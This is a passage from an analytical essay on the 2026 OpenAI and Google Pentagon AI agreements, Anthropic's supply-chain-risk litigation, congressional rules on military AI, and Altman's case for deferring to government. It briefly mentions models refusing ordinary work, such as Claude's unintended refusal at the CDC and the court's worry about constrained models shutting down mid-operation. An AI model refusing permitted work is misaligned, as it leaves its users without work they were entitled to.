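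Claude gained from the same events. It rose from 124th in the US App Store on January 28 to first on Saturday, February 28. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) described this as reaching No. 1 in US app downloads. According to Sensor Tower, the Saturday ranking was for iPhones, and Claude first passed ChatGPT in total US downloads on Monday, March 2. ChatGPT still had a mobile audience about 60 times as large.

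All of this began before the staff meeting. Sensor Tower recorded a further 8 percent rise in uninstalls on March 3, the day Altman spoke, but those users could easily have still been reacting to the deal. There is no good evidence that the remark itself led customers to leave OpenAI.

*'Cancel ChatGPT'* (Farrant, 2026) reported on March 2 that QuitGPT, the group behind the boycott, claimed more than 1.5 million people had taken action. About a week after the deal, the group claimed 2.5 million. According to FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*, that number combined people who had cancelled subscriptions, pledged to stop using the app or shared news of the boycott on social media. It is therefore not a count of lost subscribers, and OpenAI has not confirmed it. Some boycotters also objected to a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman,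 to a political group that supports Trump.

In March 2026, ChatGPT uninstalls were 413 percent higher than a year earlier, and in April they were still 132 percent higher, according to Sensor Tower data in Shopifreaks' *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (2026). These comparisons exaggerate the boycott, because ChatGPT had many more users in 2026 who could delete it. The smaller increase in April suggests that much of the anger passed quickly.

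Claude kept growing, but the dispute was only one cause. Card transactions from about 28 million US consumers show that its paying customers increased by roughly 75 percent between January and mid-May, according to The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026). EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* also credits new products and viral marketing, and dates the steepest rise to the period between late January and the end of February. Much of that period came before OpenAI's deal. ChatGPT passed one billion monthly users in May.

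## Did other companies and the courts accept the same division of authority?

Other suppliers signed with the Pentagon despite the boycott and the staff letters. By the start of May 2026, eight companies had agreed to put AI on its classified networks, and one of them, Google, had reportedly accepted in writing the division of authority that Altman described to his staff. Anthropic did not claim a say in particular operations, so the courts had to decide a different question: what the government may do to a supplier that refuses its terms.

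### Google's agreement

On April 28 The Information reported, citing one person familiar with the matter, that Google would let the Pentagon use its AI on classified work for "any lawful government purpose". Reuters said in a story carried by The Jerusalem Post that it could not verify the report. A source confirmed the deal to Axios, whose article *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* took the detailed terms from The Information. So Google almost certainly made the deal, but the only evidence for its exact wording is a single leak.

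According to the leak, the agreement gives Google no right "to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". This clause makes the same point as Altman and closely resembles one that Anthropic said it had offered the Pentagon in its own negotiations. The Pentagon's lawyers may have drafted both, or one may be a copy of the other. Either way, a company could accept this clause and still insist on red lines, as Anthropic did.

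Google also reportedly agreed to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. This is a bigger concession than the clause about operations, because a supplier can stay out of military decisions and still refuse to change its product. On March 3, Altman had claimed the right to refuse such changes to OpenAI's safety stack.

| Term | OpenAI | Google (as reported) |
|---|---|---|
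| Permitted use | "All lawful purposes" | "Any lawful government purpose" |
| Operational decisions | No published clause, but Altman told staff that the company does not make them | No right to "control or veto" lawful ones |
| Domestic surveillance | The Pentagon may not intentionally use the system to surveil Americans, including with purchased data | The AI "should not be used for" mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight |
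| Autonomous weapons | The system may not independently direct them where law or policy requires human control | The AI "should not be used for" them, including target selection, without appropriate human oversight |
| Safety settings | OpenAI claims "full discretion" | Google must help adjust them on request |

OpenAI's and Google's agreements differ most in their surveillance terms and safety settings. Charlie Bullock, the Institute for Law & AI researcher who had criticised OpenAI's first contract, thought that OpenAI's terms seemed to guarantee something about mass domestic surveillance and that Google's did not, according to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026). Other experts told Nolan that the words "should not" in Google's agreement put no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. The sentence containing those words is also ambiguous. If "without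 appropriate human oversight" applies to surveillance as well as to weapons, the agreement does not even discourage mass surveillance that a person supervises. A Google spokesperson's statement to Axios had the same ambiguity.

Google's wording on weapons is broader than OpenAI's published clause in one respect, because it mentions target selection. Neither company's terms define how much human involvement is enough. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to write a "five-second rule" into law, arguing that a person with less than five seconds to decide is only rubber-stamping the machine's choice. In late April, Congress was far from passing any limits on military AI, according to Axios.

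Bullock read the term on safety settings as requiring Google to remove a safeguard that stops the government from doing something lawful, which is somewhat stronger than Reuters' description, "help in adjusting". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Centre for the Future of Intelligence said that, on the available evidence, Google's agreement was "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's.

They are probably right, but the evidence is lopsided. OpenAI chose which clauses to publish when it needed to reassure its critics, while whoever leaked Google's terms may well have picked the most worrying ones. Bullock himself warned that unpublished parts of OpenAI's contract could undermine its assurances.

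### Google's staff and Project Maven

Close to 600 Google employees signed an open letter against the deal when news of it leaked. A researcher at Google DeepMind, the unit that builds Google's Gemini models, told Nolan anonymously that the number was around a thousand by early May.

Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, wrote on X that he had spent two months trying to prevent the agreement. His first complaint was that "Google affirms it can't veto usage". None of the OpenAI employees who criticised their company's deal had objected so directly to a supplier's lack of a veto. However, Turner may have meant whole categories of use rather than particular strikes.

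Google's management did not give way, and told staff in a memo that the company "proudly" works with the US military and would continue to. Altman had taken questions about OpenAI's agreement, but the anonymous researcher said that many colleagues at Google didn't know about their company's deal, because Google had never clearly told them that it was negotiating or had signed. The closest it had come to an answer, in the researcher's view, was a memo about "responsible AI" and military partnerships that did not explicitly mention the agreement.

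In 2018 Google's staff won a similar dispute over the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage as part of choosing targets. Thousands of employees signed a petition against it, several resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Google then published principles that included a pledge not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that pledge in February 2025.

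Laura Nolan (not the reporter), a former Google employee who resigned over Maven, gave several reasons why workers have less power now. Layoffs across the industry have made people more cautious, and technology workers never organised much when jobs were plentiful. She also said that Google learned from Maven to restrict internal communication, and closed many mailing lists and its internal social network. This makes it harder for employees to reach each other and start a petition.

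Changes outside Google probably matter at least as much. Its managers can point out that OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic had shown what might happen to a company that refused. Maven was also easier to give up because it was one project with an end date, so management could concede by letting it lapse. The 2026 agreement covers a general-purpose model on networks that most employees can't see, and they have no particular use to object to.

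Even when Google's employees changed what their company did in 2018, the effect on the military was limited because the Pentagon found other suppliers. Maven continued without Google, and by early 2026 Claude was running on classified networks as part of Palantir's Maven toolkit, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

### The agreements of May 1

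On the morning of May 1, the Pentagon announced classified agreements with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, SpaceX and Reflection, a start-up that NVIDIA backs. Oracle joined a few hours later. The approvals cover networks for secret data and the most highly classified systems.

The stated purpose was "lawful operational use", which lets the Pentagon use the AI in operations as long as the use is legal. The phrase does not show whether any of the eight companies kept a red line. Nolan reports that NVIDIA, Microsoft and Amazon accepted terms similar to those of OpenAI and xAI. The Pentagon did not announce when the models would be available or what, if anything, it was paying. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies already had contracts and others were still settling the details, so in some cases there may have been no final terms to disclose.

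Emil Michael told CNBC that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", and that the one partner the Pentagon had relied on, obviously Anthropic, "didn't really want to work with us in the way we wanted".

Having several suppliers weakens each one's bargaining position with the Pentagon. Altman had told his staff that the government might put up with an annoying safety stack if OpenAI had the best models, but OpenAI can't count on that as much when the Pentagon can quickly move a task to a competitor. Michael also said that the new group included open-source models, presumably those of NVIDIA and Reflection. The Pentagon can run and modify such models itself, which leaves the developer with no safety settings to adjust or withhold.

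But Altman's bet was not a bad one. Breaking Defense also notes reports that the NSA was using Mythos, Anthropic's new model with strong cyber abilities, despite Trump's ban. If those reports are right, the government will still tolerate a company to some degree when its model is good enough, even after publicly cutting ties with it.

### Judge Lin's ruling of August 27

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both designations on March 9, in different courts. The challenge to the designation made under section 3252 of Title 10 went to Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco. The challenge to the one made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) went to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, because only that court can hear such cases.

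Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. She set aside the section 3252 designation. She also ruled against Trump's order that all agencies stop using Anthropic's products and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing any business with the company. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorised the order to contractors.

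Lin's main finding was that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly, which the First Amendment protects. In the memo justifying the designation, Michael had listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms quietly. Lin did not believe this, because similar restrictions had applied for two years, during which the Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret clearance and praised its work.

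The government also undercut its own argument. In another filing, its lawyers wrote that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of what rights the contract gave the Pentagon. If so, signing the contract would not have removed the supposed danger.

Lin also found no sign that Anthropic could intervene during an operation. Once deployed, a Claude model does not change, and Anthropic cannot access it. The version for national security customers includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but the monitor cannot block anything and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new model before use. By then the government had fallen back on arguing that a future version could be doctored, and it conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

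Lin also held that section 3252 did not fit Anthropic's behaviour. The law concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or "subvert" a system. She read it as covering covert acts, and openly insisting on contract terms is not covert. She found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction beyond its usage policy on the chain of operational decisions.

The ruling did not give Anthropic a right to keep selling to the military on its own terms. Lin described the Pentagon as "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that she left it free to switch vendors by lawful means. The Pentagon would have had a much easier case if it had only ended the contract because it disliked Anthropic's red lines. Nothing in the ruling contradicts what Altman told his staff.

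### The D.C. Circuit's ruling of September 25

The D.C. Circuit was more receptive to the Pentagon from the start. On April 8 it refused to suspend the FASCSA designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having courts manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

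Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in a celebratory X post that "military authority and operational control" belong to the president and the Pentagon (quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*). He was defending the Pentagon's demand for "full access" to Anthropic's models, so he stretched "operational" to cover contract terms, much as Hegseth and Parnell had done in February.

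Many outsiders supported Anthropic. The court's docket, as reproduced by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, lists briefs on its side from former military service secretaries, 149 former judges, several technology trade groups and, again, employees of OpenAI and Google. Only one brief, by a fellow at the America First Policy Institute, is listed for the Pentagon. At the May 19 hearing, Judge Karen Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the department", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

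On September 25 the court upheld the designation 2–1 (No. 26-1049), with Henderson in the minority. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. They found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that Claude posed a risk covered by the law (also reported in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

FASCSA's definition covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" it so as to deny or disrupt its use. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow something, according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in the case. Under those meanings, a supplier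 can pose this risk without a bad motive. Katsas accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble, but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

Anthropic had said it has no remote switch for Claude. The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon will need new versions because it cannot make do with AI systems "trapped in amber". Each new version will contain whatever limits Anthropic has trained into it. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

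The majority also let Hegseth make "a clean break" with the company. He did not have to examine every possible use of Claude by every contractor to see whether a narrower measure would be enough.

The majority's best argument is about new versions, because a customer that depends on one company's updates depends on that company's choices, and nobody can fully inspect a large model. The claim that a mission could therefore fail "unexpectedly" is weaker. Someone would first have to miss the refusal in testing, and the government gave Lin no evidence that its tests would miss one. Any supplier's model might also refuse at a bad moment, as the commercial version of Claude did at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention without anyone intending harm.

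Henderson's dissent was about the definition. She thought that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and that Congress was aiming at "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". An honest supplier that enforces limits it has openly stated would then fall outside the law. (The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary has her arguing the opposite, apparently because someone left out a "not".)

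On the wording, the question seems fairly close. "Any person" supports the majority's reading, and perhaps "extract data" does too, since it need not involve malice. But the majority's definition is very broad, because every company that trains a model to refuse things is controlling it in a way that declines some uses.

Henderson said that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

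OpenAI is in some ways more exposed to this definition than Anthropic was. If it runs its own classifiers, as it says, it could presumably block a request mid-operation, which Anthropic could not do. OpenAI is protected because it accepted the "all lawful purposes" standard and Hegseth has not objected to its safety stack. If he did object, the September ruling would make OpenAI's promised control over refusals much harder to defend.

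### How the two rulings fit together

The rulings are compatible in how they read the statutes. Section 3252 requires an "adversary" who may "subvert" a system, while FASCSA requires only "any person" who may "manipulate" a product. Bot Mutiny reports that the D.C. Circuit majority wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under Section 3252's narrower definition.

The two rulings are much harder to reconcile on the Constitution. Lin found that the government acted because Anthropic had criticised it in public. The majority agreed that the company's advocacy was protected speech, but found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing "a contract term that the Department deemed essential". The courts also disagreed about notice. Lin saw no urgency that could excuse acting before Anthropic had a chance to respond, while the majority thought the need to move quickly was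 reason enough.

The courts differed partly because they were reviewing different actions. Lin reviewed Trump's and Hegseth's angry posts as official orders, including a ban on business unrelated to the military. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the Pentagon's decision to keep Claude out of its own supply chain, which looks far more like an ordinary purchasing decision. But Hegseth made both designations on the same day and relied heavily on the same memo by Michael, so the two courts cannot both be entirely right about his motive.

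In practice, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work on them. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with other agencies and its unrelated dealings with defence companies.

Both courts left operational decisions with the government, but they differed over Michael's claim that a supplier's restrictions amount to an "operational veto". Lin did not think such restrictions made a supplier a security threat under section 3252. The D.C. Circuit came close to accepting the claim, because it considered a company a risk to operations if it openly limits how its model is used and can build those limits into the model. That position goes well beyond denying a company a say in the Iran strike.

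### Appeals up to late 2026

Neither ruling is necessarily final. The government had already appealed Lin's March order to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) predicted that the government would also challenge Lin's August decision.

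Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear its case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the panel's reading gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. It also argued that Hegseth skipped steps Congress required and that the decision conflicts with Lin's.

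The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted on November 20 that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed panel rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but this case also involves a split panel, a broad new reading of a statute and a conflicting ruling in California, all of which can prompt a full court to take a case.

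### OpenAI's later defence work

OpenAI kept expanding its defence business while Anthropic was in court. On November 2 it announced that it had hired Dan Driscoll, secretary of the Army until two months earlier, as "senior counselor for national security modernization". According to Rogelberg (2026), *OpenAI's hire of former Pentagon official Dan Driscoll*, he will advise OpenAI's government and business partners on how to adapt policy and strategy to AI. In the Army he had promoted cheap battlefield drones and tried to replace custom-built military software with commercial products. His preference for commercial software suits OpenAI, which sells it.

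The hire continues an older pattern. In June 2024 OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former director of the NSA, to its board, and later that year it began working with Anduril on defences against drones. Gwanhoo Lee of American University told Rogelberg that the company recruits former officials to strengthen its relationship and business with the government. Lee also thought Driscoll's quick move from the Pentagon could raise concerns about conflicts of interest.

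Driscoll's job stays within the role Altman had left to OpenAI in March, advising on where the technology is useful. It may still give the company some influence over military decisions, because the policies that governments adopt now will shape what officers later ask the models to do. However, Driscoll is not an obvious route to Hegseth. He left the Pentagon after widely reported clashes with Hegseth over promotions and the scale of modernisation, and both he and Altman emphasised working with other countries in their statements about the new job.

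## Is Altman's case for leaving these decisions to the government sound?

Altman makes a good case for the narrow claim that a software company should not choose or cancel particular military operations. The case is much weaker as a reason for the company to keep its opinions to itself, or to sell to the Pentagon at all. Altman made it in pieces, across the February 28 question session on X, the March 3 all-hands and later interviews, and Pentagon officials made some parts of it more fully than Altman did.

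### Elected governments and unelected companies

Altman's most frequent argument was about democracy. Slashdot's *Sam Altman Answers Questions on X.com About Pentagon Deal, Threats to Anthropic* reproduces much of the question session, in which he said the leaders of private companies should not have "as much power as our democratically elected government". TechRadar's *‘Find a way to work together’* quotes him later telling the journalist Laurie Segall that the most important national security decisions belong to a democratic process and the people appointed through it, "not me, and not the CEO of some other lab".

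Altman seems fairly serious about this. Kahn reports that Altman had long thought it might be better if the government built artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can), though he considered that unlikely.

Scholars of the military have defended a similar rule for soldiers. In *Armed Servants* (2003), the political scientist Peter Feaver argues that elected civilians have the right to be wrong. Officers may advise against an operation but must carry it out if the civilians go ahead. The reasoning applies quite well to companies, since voters can remove a president but not a general or Sam Altman.

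But unlike soldiers, who have to obey orders, companies can ordinarily refuse to sell to the military. Refusing to supply a war is different from commanding it, because the president can still fight with something else, so this freedom doesn't conflict with civilian control of the military. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute was defending it when she praised Anthropic for standing by its business choices.

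The best reply is that in February the Pentagon had no quick substitute for Claude on its classified networks. If Anthropic had withdrawn during a war, the effect could have been close to a veto, whatever the company intended. This reply was much weaker by May, when the Pentagon had agreements with eight suppliers.

Philosophers have argued over nearly the same division of responsibility. Michael Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), holds soldiers responsible for how they fight and political leaders responsible for the war itself. OpenAI similarly claims a say over some methods but none over the choice of war. Jeff McMahan, in *Killing in War* (2009), thinks this division lets soldiers off too easily, because people who kill for an unjust cause do wrong even if they follow the rules of war. His objection is, if anything, stronger against a company, since a soldier who refuses to fight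 may go to prison, whereas OpenAI could have refused military work and kept selling ChatGPT to businesses.

The law is mostly consistent with Walzer's view. After the Second World War, American tribunals at Nuremberg acquitted executives from the chemical company IG Farben and the arms maker Krupp of waging aggressive war, but convicted many of them of other crimes, including using slave labour. A British military court sentenced two suppliers of Zyklon B to death because they knew the SS was using the gas to kill people. So a supplier can be guilty of knowingly helping with a crime, but is not normally held responsible for the decision to go to war.

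Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says ‘Government Should Be More Powerful Than Corporations.’ Which Government?* raised a different problem. OpenAI operates in all but seven countries, and one of the countries where it operates is Canada, which Trump has threatened to annex. If elected governments outrank companies, Canada's government should outrank OpenAI too, and Altman's principle doesn't say which government to follow when the two want opposite things. An American company can reasonably answer that it is subject to American law first, but that argument rests on jurisdiction rather than democracy.

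### Who decides what is lawful?

Altman's argument from democracy works best if deferring to the Pentagon means deferring to voters and their representatives. Under an "all lawful purposes" contract, deferring to the Pentagon mostly means deferring to the executive branch, which wants to use the model and is also usually the first to decide whether the use is legal. Kahn reports that Leo Gao, who works on alignment at OpenAI, called the contract's additional language "window dressing" around the "all lawful purposes" permission.

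The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but it had not done so against Iran or Venezuela, the examples Altman used. Presidents have long ordered strikes without a declaration, and lawyers disagree about how far that power extends. But the president made the decision in both cases, so a company that deferred to it was not deferring to Congress.

The argument also requires some trust that the executive will stay within the law. Altman said in the question session that the US government "does its best to follow law and policy". He told Segall that he still mostly trusted checks and balances, but acknowledged that many people did not and that he had been "miscalibrated" about how strong their mistrust was.

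### What Congress has done about military AI

Congress has set few rules of its own, and much of what it had enacted by 2026 only requires the Pentagon to report information. The Pentagon still sets its own policy on autonomous weapons through a directive. The defence policy act for fiscal 2024 requires it to tell Congress when it changes that directive, and the act for 2025 requires regular reports on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys.

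The annual defence policy bill for fiscal 2027 contains the most serious attempt to go further. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on June 10, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would write the directive's vague demand for "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and make it more specific. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and shut it off, and the system would have to record how it selected targets. The Pentagon would have to track failures and near misses. The draft would also prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

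The Republican majority accepted this text, which largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The text also includes parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Kelly wanted to ensure humans keep authority over lethal force.

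The draft would not have prevented much of what OpenAI's critics feared. It largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It does not ban AI from nuclear targeting, as Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed, and its protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in other Democratic bills. The Arms Control Association notes that the draft also gives an important testing role to an office whose budget the Pentagon has asked to cut by two-thirds.

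The bill moved slowly. The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing the House bill with the Senate committee's draft in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. A week later, the Center for American Progress was still asking lawmakers to include robust limits in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

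A later text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated December 8 and has a blank for the bill number. The committee's rules were therefore not yet law and will bind the Pentagon only if the version the president signs includes them.

Altman has a fair answer to the complaint about Congress, and it is a good reason for OpenAI not to pick targets. The president is elected too, Congress can pass a law or cut off funding when it wants to, and its failure to act doesn't give a software company the authority to decide in its place.

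Altman's argument is not a good reason to give up limits that Congress hasn't considered. Anthropic's two exceptions took nothing away from Congress, since they would have applied only to Anthropic's product and the Pentagon could have bought another. As Axios pointed out in April, contracts with the Pentagon may stay open to loopholes and workarounds until there are new laws.

### What commanders know

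Altman only hinted at the argument that suppliers know too little to judge military operations. He wrote of the Pentagon's staff that "I cannot imagine doing their work". At the all-hands, according to NDTV, he also distinguished between technical expertise and opinions on military actions.

The full argument would be that a commander has secret intelligence, knows the alternatives to a strike, and has to answer for the result, while an OpenAI engineer may know only what was in the news.

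This is a strong argument about a single strike, but it doesn't extend to whole categories of use. People can form a reasonable view on whether the government should track millions of Americans without seeing secret intelligence. Better information also doesn't guarantee better judgement. In 2003 the US government had far more intelligence on Iraq than the war's critics did, but it was still wrong about weapons of mass destruction.

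Suppliers also know things that commanders don't, such as how their models tend to fail. The Pentagon wants their technical advice, but that advice can amount to an objection to an operation. Suppose an OpenAI engineer at Central Command finds that a model often misidentifies schools as barracks in satellite images, and a strike based on its output is due that night. Reporting the problem would be giving technical advice, but also a very good reason to delay the strike. Staff who took "You don't get to weigh in" too literally might hesitate to speak up.

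### Objecting in the middle of an operation

Emil Michael, the Pentagon undersecretary, worried that a supplier could let troops down in the middle of a fight. Altman addressed this in the question session, saying OpenAI would turn its system off if the Pentagon broke the rules, which he thought very unlikely, but not "because we disagree with a particular (legal military) decision". He added, "We trust their authority."

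Altman was right about this. A military can plan around a fixed ban, but not around a tool whose maker might change its mind at any moment. People could die if the tool stopped working halfway through a rescue.

But OpenAI's promise to enforce its rules creates some of the same risk. Someone at OpenAI has to look at what the Pentagon is doing, possibly as it happens, and judge whether it breaks a rule. OpenAI also says its contract lets it change its safeguards at its own discretion if the models aren't refusing what they should. That may give it more power to interrupt an operation than Anthropic had.

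OpenAI can reply that the two sides agreed on the rules beforehand, so a shutdown would not come as a complete surprise. That reply is stronger for a clear breach than for an arguable one. When a user asked whether a later dispute over legality might get OpenAI itself labelled a supply chain risk, Altman said he was worried about that and added, "If we have to take on that fight we will". The D.C. Circuit's September ruling has made that fight harder to win.

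A supplier could still leave by giving notice, finishing the work it has promised and declining to renew. In his February 26 statement, Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move smoothly to another provider if it dropped Anthropic. Such an orderly exit would address most of Michael's worry.

### If careful companies withdraw

Altman predicted at the all-hands that xAI would do whatever the Pentagon wanted. This is a version of the old argument that if a careful seller refuses, a careless one will make the sale and the world will be slightly worse off.

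The philosopher Bernard Williams gave a well-known counterexample in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). George, a chemist who needs work, opposes chemical and biological weapons but could get a job researching them. If he turns it down, a more eager chemist will take it and do the research faster. Williams did not think this settled the question, because George is responsible for his own actions in a way that he isn't for the other chemist's.

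People who care only about results will not find George's scruples convincing, but they should still worry that the argument has no clear limit, since a seller can nearly always find a worse competitor. OpenAI does not fully accept the argument itself. It says it won't allow its technology to direct autonomous weapons, even though by Altman's account xAI might.

A more practical objection is that OpenAI itself replaced Anthropic. According to Hvylya, Michael recalled that he urgently needed alternatives and "called Sam, and he was willing to jump". Jonathan Iwry, of the Wharton business school's Accountable AI Lab, told Fortune (2026) that companies serious about safety could have "closed ranks" against the Pentagon for the public's sake. He said they instead behaved like market rivals and let the administration "play them off against one another".

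A united front might have worked for a while. Axios reported on February 27 that Google and other leading companies adopting the same red lines could "massively complicate" the Pentagon's efforts to replace Claude. xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms, but it could not have replaced Claude quickly on its own.

"Closing ranks" through a formal pact would have carried legal risk. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against a group of Washington lawyers who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city paid them more. A boycott over ethics is different from one over fees, though, and the companies could each have refused separately.

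Altman asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to every company, hoping to keep standards from slipping. Two months later, Google reportedly accepted weaker terms. OpenAI may not have caused this, since Google could well have signed a similar deal anyway. But it is evidence against the hope that one careful company working with the Pentagon would set a minimum standard for the others.

The strength of the replacement argument therefore depends on OpenAI's safeguards, which outsiders can't check. A company that profits from a sale also has a motive to find the argument convincing. OpenAI played this down in the question session, putting the deal's value at "a few million $" against more than $20 billion in revenue. The small sum makes quick profit an unlikely motive, but the contract could lead to much more defence work.

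### Altman's promise to refuse unconstitutional orders

Altman's deference had a limit from the start. On the morning of February 27, he said that companies should work with the military as long as it respected legal protections and the red lines he shared with Anthropic, Bond and Brumfiel reported. If the government asked OpenAI to do something unconstitutional or illegal, he wrote on X, "we will walk away. Please come visit me in jail if necessary" (quoted in Kanchwala, 2026, *'I Would Rather Go To Jail'*). He made a similar promise in his March 2 memo about any order he believed was unconstitutional, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will amend Defense Department deal to prevent mass surveillance*.

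The reference to jail is partly literal, since the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth had threatened to use against Anthropic, allows up to a year in prison for wilful violations.

This promise can be consistent with having no say in operations. An employee who thinks the Venezuela raid was foolish is disagreeing with a decision that the government had the authority to make. Nobody has the authority to give an unconstitutional order, so refusing one doesn't take away any of the elected government's authority.

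Altman's exception for unconstitutional orders is hard to apply because someone at OpenAI has to decide whether an order is unconstitutional, probably long before a court does. Many legal scholars think a president needs approval from Congress to start a war on the scale of the one with Iran. If they are right, the exception might cover Iran, which Altman used as his example of a decision that staff don't get to weigh in on. Courts usually avoid ruling on such disputes, so OpenAI could always say the law was unsettled. Altman was probably thinking of domestic abuses, not the war powers of Congress.

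In the question session, Altman pledged that OpenAI would not carry out mass domestic surveillance even if it became legal, because "it violates the Constitution", according to Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026). If Congress legalized it, Altman would be setting his own reading of the Constitution against that of the elected legislature, at least until the courts ruled. This is hard to reconcile with his broader statements about elected governments and private companies. It also resembles Anthropic's refusal to allow a use that might be legal.

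Boaz Barak thinks the firmest limits belong on uses that would stop voters from correcting the government, and this view helps reconcile the two positions. A company that believes in deferring to democracy has good reason to refuse to help a government entrench itself. This reasoning would have justified at least Anthropic's red line on surveillance.

### Deciding, objecting and refusing

"You don't get to weigh in on that" could rule out deciding on an operation, giving an opinion about it, or refusing to work on it. Altman's arguments support ruling out only the first, for both OpenAI and its employees. Employees have even less claim to decide than the company does. An engineer who secretly altered a model to spoil a strike would be overriding both the government and OpenAI, with no authority from either.

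Altman's argument doesn't require OpenAI to stay silent about military operations. Voters judge wars partly by listening to people who know something about them, and anyone who argues from democracy should welcome more of that. Even generals give their opinions. By law, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff is the president's principal military adviser, and that advice includes whether an operation is a good idea. The Pentagon is free to ignore OpenAI's opinion of the Iran strike, since building chatbots gives a company no special insight into Iran. But both courts in Anthropic's case treated its public advocacy as protected speech.

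Employees have at least as strong a claim to speak. California law bars employers from controlling their workers' political activities. Staff with security clearances have to keep secrets, but that doesn't stop them from saying they oppose a war.

Altman's position on refusal is less clear. Gizmodo reports that on March 5 he criticised companies that stop working for the government because they dislike its leaders, and said that "we have to trust in the democratic process". This criticism has little force against a company that was willing to work for the administration on all but two kinds of use, though it would have some merit if every major supplier boycotted one party's administration. The reliability argument limits how suddenly a supplier may leave, and the replacement argument gives a careful company a reason to sell, but neither creates a duty to sell.

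OpenAI said in the February 28 session that it would not ask employees to support Pentagon projects if they didn't want to, Slashdot reports. Soldiers have less freedom to refuse. In *Gillette v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court held that the exemption for conscientious objectors covers people who oppose all war, not those who object only to a particular war.

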